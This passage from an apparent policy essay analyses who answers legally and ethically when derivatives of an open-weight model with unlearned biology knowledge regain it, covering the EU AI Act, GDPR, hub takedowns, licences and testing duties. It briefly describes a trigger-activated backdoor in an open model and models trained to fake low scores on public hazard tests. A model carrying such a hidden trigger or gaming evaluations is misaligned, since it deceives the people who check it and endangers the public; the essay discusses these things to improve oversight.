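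In its Model Report to the AI Office, the provider must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering the model safe would no longer hold. For an unlearned model, these should include fine-tuning on medical text. If the reasons do fail, the provider must update the report. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The provider could therefore have warned the AI Office about the hospital's exact use of the model without the hospital ever hearing of the warning.

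Incident reporting has the opposite weakness, because the duty to report starts only after somebody has been harmed or something has been seriously damaged. Providers must tell modifiers and users how to report serious incidents, and if their model contributed to a death, they must notify the AI Office within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The report must explain any failure of a safety measure. If a tester finds that a derivative has regained the removed biology knowledge, that doesn't count as a serious incident, though it may be a reason to update the Model Report.

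### Whether filtering can take a model out of the systemic-risk class

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can cite its data curation as evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. If the provider concedes that the model has them, the European Commission doesn't accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption. Filtering could count as evidence that the model lacks these capabilities or as a safety measure, and the Code of Practice lists it as a safety measure.

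Filtering one subject out of the training data probably won't show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. A model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP without virology papers may still match the best models at programming, mathematics and everything else. The provider could still argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous biology, but that argument will probably fail too, because the Commission will treat the missing biology as a safety measure. Filtering could help only if it were so broad that the model fell behind the leading models generally, and few companies would use that much computation to train such a model.

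The provider can instead count filtering, and unlearning if it is robust enough, towards its duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risk. This seems to me the right policy, or at least a defensible one, because a provider that escaped the systemic-risk class by claiming removal would also escape the duty to keep checking whether the claim was true. If the Commission ever accepted such an argument, the provider would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts behind the decision.

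### What the original developer can foresee

The Commission holds those who make large-scale modifications to systemic-risk models responsible because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change in risk. The Commission doesn't say that the original provider can foresee, and must assess, every change below the compute threshold, and its reasoning doesn't imply this. Compute is a poor guide to what a provider can predict. A short fine-tune on medical papers has a fairly predictable effect on an unlearned model, whereas a merge with an undocumented model takes no training and could have effects that nobody expects.

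The Code of Practice requires signatories to consider fine-tuning attacks, nearly all of which use far less compute than the threshold. The provider of a systemic-risk model therefore has to consider small modifications by other people. The provider of an unlearned model could reasonably test the common 4-bit formats, fine-tuning on unrelated text and on harmless biology, and, if B is public, an average of U and B, but could not be expected to test every merge.

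The passage implies very little for the real U, because Article 55 imposes no duties for a model without systemic risk. Even if the developer knows that the hospital's fine-tuning could restore the removed biology knowledge, this part of the Act doesn't require a warning.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, is the provider of a small derivative. The stranger who converts U to 4 bits isn't one. The Commission counts later changes as part of U's lifecycle only if U's developer makes them or has them made, and says that "different considerations" apply to changes by others. The 4-bit copy may therefore have no provider of its own, and U's developer can argue that the copy isn't U. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a court hearing a claim for damages could decide differently what the developer should have foreseen.

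### The hub and its takedowns

The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model to a hub, not the hub, as the model's provider. Uploading the model places it on the market, but the hub doesn't meet the Act's definition of a provider because it neither develops the model nor publishes it under its own name. A hub that trains and publishes its own model is the provider of that model.

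As a host under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hub must still give people a way to report illegal content, and it risks liability if it knows about such content and fails to act quickly. It has no general duty to inspect what people upload. A model doesn't become illegal just by regaining its knowledge of virology, so a report that a derivative scores 60% on the WMDP questions probably wouldn't oblige the hub to act.

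The next step would depend on the hub's own rules. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the version in force in August 2026. Hugging Face can remove content or disable access to it, and can suspend or close accounts. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas appears to classify this clause as a rule for Australian users. That clause doesn't cover hazardous scientific knowledge, but in another, Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. It could use this power against a dangerous derivative but doesn't promise to do so.

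Hugging Face has a more definite procedure for intellectual property complaints. In the steps quoted by ConductAtlas, it checks the notice, informs the uploader and disables the content. If the uploader objects, the complainant has 14 US business days to go to court before the content may return. The quoted steps apply to the content named in the notice and its uploader and don't extend a takedown to derivatives, so anyone who wants those removed too would probably have to name each one.

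Taking down U would not stop the merge or the 4-bit copy from working, because each contains a complete set of weights. The hospital's private copy would also keep working. The Victorian adapter would lose its base on the hub, but its users could load it onto a saved copy of U, or onto B, which has all the biology knowledge.

Removing a model from one host may also prompt people to copy it to others. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, it gave uploaders a short period before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to download the models and re-upload them to Hugging Face. A hub that plans to remove a model because its knowledge removal failed would do better not to announce the date.

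Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central to its rules, including people's consent to how content on the site represents them. Someone whose personal data has reappeared in a derivative model therefore has a better argument for removal under that principle than a biosecurity researcher has. Data protection law may give that person an even stronger argument.

### When the removed knowledge is personal data

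Suppose the developer of U had removed people's names, addresses and medical histories instead of hazardous biology. The hospital, as a user of the model, would then have its own duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however little compute it used for fine-tuning.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed such cases in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Much depends on whether the model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data, or obtain it through ordinary questions, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

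If the model still contains personal data and its developer trained it unlawfully, a different organisation that deploys it can't just rely on the developer. The Board expects that organisation to make an appropriate assessment of whether the model was developed through unlawful processing. The assessment should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it must be more thorough when the risks are higher. The hospital would have to read what U's developer published about its data and search for rulings against the developer, and it should keep a record of both.

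If the developer made the model anonymous before the hospital received it, the developer's earlier violation shouldn't affect the hospital's use. A removal claim therefore has considerable legal value, because successful removal can free later users from the effects of that violation. The GDPR still applies to any patient data the hospital adds.

But that value may not hold after the model is modified. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, unrelated fine-tuning restored verbatim recall of removed news articles. If a short, ordinary fine-tune can also restore recall of names and addresses, it is hard to call fine-tuning an unlikely means of extracting them, at least when anyone can download the model. In that case, U might never have been anonymous. Even if it was, the hospital should test its own fine-tune, since a derivative can contain personal data that U did not reveal.

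Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also includes a duty to tell others about erasure requests. Under Article 17(2), a controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) that has made personal data public and must erase it has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person has asked for copies to be deleted. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If publishing weights that contain personal data counts as making that data public, U's developer might have to contact people who built on U. The hub's list of declared derivatives would make some of them easy to contact. This reading of Article 17(2) is fairly natural, but courts may not apply it to weights in this way.

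Hobbyists are less likely to be exempt under the GDPR than under the AI Act. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that this doesn't cover publishing personal data on the internet for an unlimited audience. Someone who uploads a merge for fun may fall outside the AI Act because the activity isn't commercial, but still be responsible for personal data in the merge.

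Later court decisions have mostly concerned original developers. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Two copyright rulings in November 2025 concerned whether a model contains its training data. A Munich court found that the weights of OpenAI's models contained song lyrics the models had memorised, while the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the images used to train it. The two cases involved different models and different laws, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. None of the three courts decided what someone who fine-tunes another company's model must check.

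### What a licence can require

A developer could use the licence to require anyone who modifies the model to preserve a knowledge removal, or at least to mention it. The common licences require neither.

Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, lets people modify a work however they like. If they pass on the result, they must include the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep the attribution notices from the original's NOTICE file, if it has one. U's developer could put a sentence about the removal in that file. It is doubtful whether such a sentence counts as an attribution notice, but anyone who copied the whole file would pass it on. The licence's definition of derivative works also excludes works that "remain separable" from the original. The maker of the Victorian adapter, who distributes none of U's weights, could argue that the adapter is separable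 and that these conditions don't apply.

Google's Gemma Terms of Use, which cover models such as Gemma 3, are more restrictive. Anyone who distributes a derivative must also impose Google's list of prohibited uses on the people who receive it. Derivatives include some models trained on Gemma's output. A licence can therefore pass an obligation on to later recipients, but this obligation concerns what people do with the model. A modifier who restored lost knowledge for a permitted purpose wouldn't breach it merely by doing so.

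The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, used for early versions of Stable Diffusion, comes closer to what a developer would need after a failed removal. It calls for users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, but gives much less guidance on what should happen to derivatives of the old version.

A developer who writes stronger terms may lose the open-source exemption under the European Commission's criteria for a free licence.

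| Term in U's licence | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Credit the developer and keep its notices | Yes |
| Release derivatives under the same terms | Yes |
| Pass on a notice about the removal | Probably, since it resembles attribution |
| Do not use the model to develop biological weapons | Yes, if the restriction is proportionate |
| Do not restore the removed knowledge | Doubtful, since it restricts modification |
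| Do not distribute the model | No |
| Obtain a separate licence above a certain number of users | No |

The fifth term is the difficult one. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas where that use would pose a significant risk to public safety, but it describes modification as a right to make changes freely, without payment "or other restrictions". A ban on restoring virology knowledge restricts changes to the weights, whatever people use them for. The developer could argue that the ban serves the same purpose as a permitted restriction on use. If that argument failed, the developer would have to produce the documentation from which open models are exempt, which would at least provide a proper place to record the removal claim.

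The developer could also ask people to register before they download U, so it could contact them if the removal failed. The Commission allows user verification for safety and security, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly. But it treats the collection of personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A mailing list for safety warnings might meet this exception, but it would no longer do so if the developer also used it for marketing.

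All these terms depend on a right that the developer may not have. The Commission says open-source licensing uses copyright, but EU copyright protects the free and creative choices of a human author. People choose a model's data and settings, but an optimisation program calculates the weights, so it is uncertain whether the weights reflect enough human creativity to qualify. The EU's database right also fits poorly, because it protects collections of independent items that people can consult individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

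If weights have no copyright, a licence can still work as a contract, but generally only between the people who agreed to it. The hospital accepted the terms when it downloaded U. Someone who later downloads the merge from a stranger's page may have accepted only the stranger's terms, or none. U's developer would then have little basis for making that person preserve the removal or pass on the notice.

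## Who ought to answer when a derivative has the knowledge again

A derivative of U can regain the biology knowledge without anyone having broken a rule, which leaves open who ought to answer for it. Answering for it can mean warning people beforehand, testing the model, correcting a false description or paying for harm, and these duties need not all fall on the same person. Who has which duty depends mostly on four things: who controlled the change, who could have foreseen its effect, who could have tested for it at reasonable cost, and who made a statement that others relied on.

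### Control over the change

The argument from control holds that people answer for what they choose to do and not for what they can't prevent. The hospital alone decided to fine-tune U and picked the notes, and U's developer could neither stop the fine-tuning nor undo it. On this argument, the hospital therefore answers for the knowledge that came back. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, companies that favour open weights concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

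Dividing responsibility by contribution is more defensible than making the developer answer for everything people do with the published weights. The developer controlled what was left in U's weights, and the hospital controlled what its fine-tuning did to them. The developer did give up control of the weights voluntarily. They could have filtered the training data, kept U on their own servers or never published B, and someone who takes a step they can't reverse has more reason to be careful. But if publishing the weights made the developer answer for every later use, they would also answer for a terrorist's year of hostile training, and modifiers would have little reason to take care.

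Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat a modified model's output as a joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model. They suggest separating the two contributions by keeping the base model and testing it too. If the base model doesn't show the fault, they consider it reasonable to blame the customisation.

When the knowledge was unlearned, that comparison can lead to blaming the wrong party. If U scores 29% and the hospital's model 60%, the hospital seems to have caused the problem, even if its notes contained no virology and the knowledge was in U's weights all along. Fine-tuning a model that never had the knowledge on the same notes would give a fairer comparison. Hacker and Holweg do allow for this case, because they would still hold the original provider liable for failing to warn about known limitations.

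### Foreseeability of the effect

Someone who can predict that an ordinary, lawful act will have a dangerous effect should warn the people likely to do it. Published experiments show that unrelated fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. A developer who uses unlearning ought to know about these experiments, but the engineers at a hospital that fine-tunes the model may well not. So the developer should warn the hospital, and shares the responsibility if they don't.

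Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) object in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that original developers are unlikely to predict or address the risks of every possible modification. The scale of modification supports their objection. When they wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which also lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Nobody could foresee, for example, the result of a stranger merging U with nine undocumented models.

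The developer only has to foresee the common kinds of modification, though, and can test an example of each.

A harder problem is that crimes can be foreseeable too. Thousands of models on the hub have already had their refusals removed, so the developer can predict that somebody will deliberately try to restore the biology knowledge. The developer should therefore test U against such attempts before publishing it, and perhaps not publish it, but isn't responsible for the restorer's choice. Foreseeability can also reward ignorance, because a developer who never tests can say that they didn't know. Developers should therefore be held to what a competent developer would have learned from published research.

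A warning also changes what other people can foresee. Once U's model card states that fine-tuning on medical text may restore the removed biology knowledge, a hospital that goes ahead without testing can no longer put all the blame on the developer.

### The ability to test

Under a principle from law and economics, when several people could prevent a harm, the duty should fall on the least-cost avoider, the one who can prevent it most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg apply this principle when they argue that the AI Act's model rules should cover models that only write code, because one developer can act at the source instead of a thousand companies acting downstream.

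For removed knowledge, the cheapest person to test depends on the derivative. The developer can test a common 4-bit format once for everybody who will use it, but only the hospital has the hospital's fine-tune. Suppose it runs the 1,076 biology questions in O'Brien and colleagues' test without visible options, and each question with one of its four answers takes 200 tokens. Running a model, as opposed to training it, takes about 2 · P · D FLOP, so the test takes

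2 × (8 × 10^9) × (1,076 × 4 × 200) ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP

The hospital's fine-tuning took 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, so the test adds about 3%.

A cheap test is far less thorough than OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Williams and colleagues add that modifiers may know little about how the original model was made, and can degrade a safeguard without realising it. But the hospital only needs to notice a large change, and this test would easily show a rise from 29% to 60%. The hospital can read the result without experts in virology, but the developer has to publish the questions so that the hospital knows which ones to run.

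Microsoft and NVIDIA put more of the work on the organisation that runs the model. Scovetta (2026) announced their joint paper on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies warn that such organisations may have to supply the safety controls that a closed model's provider would handle, and that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

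They advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". The organisation first checks a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches the one the developer published, and only then relies on tests of the model's behaviour. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

This order is sensible because tests of behaviour can miss what somebody has hidden. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put a backdoor into an open Qwen model, which then handed over a project's login credentials when a trigger appeared in its input. Somebody might hide restored biology knowledge in the same way, so that the model scored 29% until a user typed the right phrase.

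A valid signature would show the hospital that it had downloaded U and not B under U's name. It wouldn't cover the fine-tune, because any change to the weights invalidates it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, presents signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users. A modifier is both, so the hospital would have to check U's signature, fine-tune the model, test it and, if it passed the file on, sign the result. The developer could also test and sign their own 4-bit copies of U, giving people less reason to download a stranger's.

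### A statement on which others relied

The hospital chose U partly because of the removal claim. Someone who makes a claim to influence other people's choices should answer to those who reasonably rely on it if it is false or misleading. So if U's card gave the impression that the removal would survive fine-tuning, the developer should answer to the hospital. A modifier who copies the claim into their derivative's card is also making it, and should answer for it too.

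Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that a company that puts its brand on somebody else's general-purpose model should count as its provider, because people's trust in the brand extends to the model. The company could avoid provider status by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". That rule is reasonable for general duties, but a brand is too vague to count as a removal claim. People who see the hospital's name on a model may assume that the hospital checked it, but they won't conclude that it lacks knowledge of virology.

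The main problem with basing responsibility on developers' statements is that it penalises candour. A developer who tests a removal and publishes the results takes on responsibility that a developer who publishes B without comment avoids. Many developers already document very little, and their lawyers might advise them to document less. In principle, this objection can be answered, because a careful developer can limit the exposure by naming the modifications and the budget that the claim covers, and a silent one still has duties based on control and foreseeability. In practice, developers will publish detailed claims only if customers or regulators reward them for it.

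Reliance is also limited to people who knew about the statement. If somebody uses a derivative to make a pathogen, the victims won't have read U's model card. A statement can therefore determine what the developer owes the hospital, but any duty to the public has to rest on the other three grounds.

### What companies and scholars want

According to Microsoft, the July letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including NVIDIA, OpenAI, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They argue that openness lets many people find weaknesses and fix them. Removal research partly supports this, since outside researchers discovered how easily unlearning fails. But a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded, and the signatories don't propose that any particular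 party should check derivatives.

Williams and colleagues, who favour more regulation, found surprisingly few verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. This scarcity gives the signatories' position some support, but it is a poor reason to wait for proof where the first proven case could be an epidemic.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in his reply to the letter. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and agrees with much of the letter, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models could quickly help people weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

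Amodei's proposal would make the original developer responsible at the last point when they control the weights. It would probably do little about U, because he supports exempting less capable models. For larger models, testers would have to fine-tune an unlearned model before scoring it, or the model could pass with its dangerous knowledge intact. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and some of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services used to run open ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes a middle position, supporting openness where people can manage the risks and calling for investment in public readiness.

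Williams and colleagues would start with rules requiring original developers to address the risks of later modification, along with voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers. They think governments should add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also suggest that developers limit which modifications people can make. This suits a model behind an API, but the developer of a downloadable model can only make the removal more durable or decide not to publish the model.

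Hacker and Holweg would give modifiers more duties. Under their "federated compliance", the original provider tests the base model with standard benchmarks, and the modifier tests the changed model in the setting where people will use it. Small companies would get simpler procedures but keep their liability. To decide who becomes a provider, Hacker and Holweg combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. They would also treat anyone who becomes a provider this way as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which means they may have to pay for harm that a defect causes.

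Consequence scanning could catch restored biology knowledge, which the Commission's one-third criterion misses. There is good reason not to rely on compute alone. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. But consequence scanning could also make the hospital a provider and a manufacturer because of knowledge that U's developer left in the weights. To be fair to the hospital, the test would have to depend on where the knowledge came from as well as whether the risk went up.

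### Applying the grounds to six cases

Two more cases show how widely the grounds apply. In one, somebody deliberately trains U on virology papers until it scores 60%, then uploads the result. In the other, a user loads two adapters onto U at once, the Victorian one and another author's adapter for nursing advice. Suppose U scores about 30% with either adapter alone and 50% with both.

| Case | Control | Foreseeability | Cheapest useful test | Statement |
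|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fine-tune | Hospital | Developer | Hospital | Developer, if the claim seemed to cover fine-tuning |
| Victorian adapter on U | Hobbyist | Developer | Hobbyist | Hobbyist, if they repeat the claim |
| Merge of U and F | Person merging | Person merging, if F's card names B | Person merging | Person merging, if they repeat the claim |
| 4-bit copy | Person converting | Developer | Developer | Developer, if the claim seemed to cover 4-bit copies |
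| Deliberate restoration | Restorer | Restorer, and developer in general terms | Developer, before release | Restorer, if they keep the claim |
| Two adapters on U | User | Probably nobody | User | Nobody |

The deliberate restoration is the clearest case, because the restorer knew what they were doing and answers for the result. The developer answers separately for deciding to publish U. If U was safe to release only without the biology knowledge, and 60 samples were enough to restore it, the developer tested too little or took too large a risk. If the restorer needed a skilled team and months of work, the developer has much less to answer for.

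The developer bears most of the responsibility for the 4-bit copy. The person who converted U controlled the conversion but meant to change nothing, and the developer could easily have predicted that someone would do it. The test above takes about 46 minutes at 5 trillion operations a second. If the developer had run it and warned that 4-bit copies regain the knowledge, anyone who published one without passing on the warning would be responsible for that omission.

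The grounds for responsibility conflict most sharply in the hospital case. The hospital had control and could run the test, while the developer could foresee the effect and had made the claim. Much of this conflict disappears when their duties are considered separately, because the developer should have warned and the hospital should have tested. If neither did, both are responsible, and the developer bears more of the blame if the model card suggested that fine-tuning was safe.

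The person who merged U with F should have noticed the problem if F's card named B. If it didn't, they could hardly have known without comparing the weights, and F's uploader shares the blame because they left out the parent. The uploader isn't to blame for the biology knowledge in F, because they never claimed that F lacked it. Someone who publishes a merge of unknown parents should still test it, or at least not repeat the claim made about U.

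The hobbyist should name U as the adapter's base and report U's score with the adapter loaded. The hobbyist isn't responsible if a user loads the adapter onto B instead.

Neither adapter's author knew about the other adapter, and a user who wanted Victorian nursing advice had no reason to think about pathogens. If the user runs the combination privately, it seems better to accept that nobody is to blame than to invent a culprit. But a user who offers it to the public should test it, because nobody else knows that it exists.

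### Dividing the work

These verdicts suggest a practical arrangement. The developer would state which modifications the removal withstands and publish the tests. Anyone who publishes a derivative would rerun those tests or stop claiming that the knowledge has been removed. The hub would show on the derivative's page whether anyone has retested it.

The developer's share would take very little computing. Testing U in four 4-bit formats, after nine fine-tunes the size of the hospital's, and in ten blends with B would take about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 155,000 of the compute used to train B. Staff time would cost more than the computing, though shared tools can reduce it. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that it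 combines shared risk definitions, tests and further training to reduce the risks, and that it is publicly available on GitHub. A standard removal test would fit well in Model Risk Bench.

Some developers would respond by limiting their claims to the file as released. The hospital would be disappointed, but it would at least know to test its own model or choose another.

Modifiers would often drop the claim, because dropping it takes no effort and even an hour of testing is a lot to ask of somebody who spends ten minutes converting a model. Most derivatives would then carry no removal claim, which is still better than an unchecked one. The developer might never hear about the tests that modifiers did run. Orrick notes that the AI Act doesn't require modifiers to pass information back to the original provider, and recommends contracts with reporting duties and audit rights. Two companies can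 sign such a contract, but a hobbyist who downloads a file is unlikely to honour one.

The hub would have to build and update the labels and handle disputes about them. It couldn't label private models or combinations of adapters, and it would struggle with derivatives whose parent isn't named. Tse and colleagues list watermarks in the weights as a way to identify copies even after modification. If the developer put a watermark only in U, and the watermark survived the fine-tuning or merging, it could show whether a derivative came from U or B.

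A hub also shouldn't be the only judge. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes platforms that host large numbers of models as influential intermediaries, and control over safety labels would give them more influence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA, which publishes its own open models, was expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of models and modifications. A public body running this database could hold the test results independently and keep them after an uploader deleted a page.

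Labels could also do harm, because a list of derivatives whose removal had failed would help anyone looking for a model with weapons knowledge. The hub could show the same label, "no current removal claim", for failed and untested derivatives, and report failures privately to U's developer. Honest users would lose some information, but they should treat both kinds of model with the same caution anyway.

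Some uploaders would cheat, for example by training a model to get the public questions wrong while keeping the knowledge. Spot checks with unpublished questions would catch some of them. With Li and colleagues' 122 unpublished biology questions, a guesser's score would have a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, small enough to tell 29% from 60%. It would be fairest for the developers who advertise removals and the hubs that profit from hosting models to keep the questions secret and pay for the checks, because a fee for every upload would drive away hobbyists well before it deterred anyone restoring weapons knowledge on purpose.
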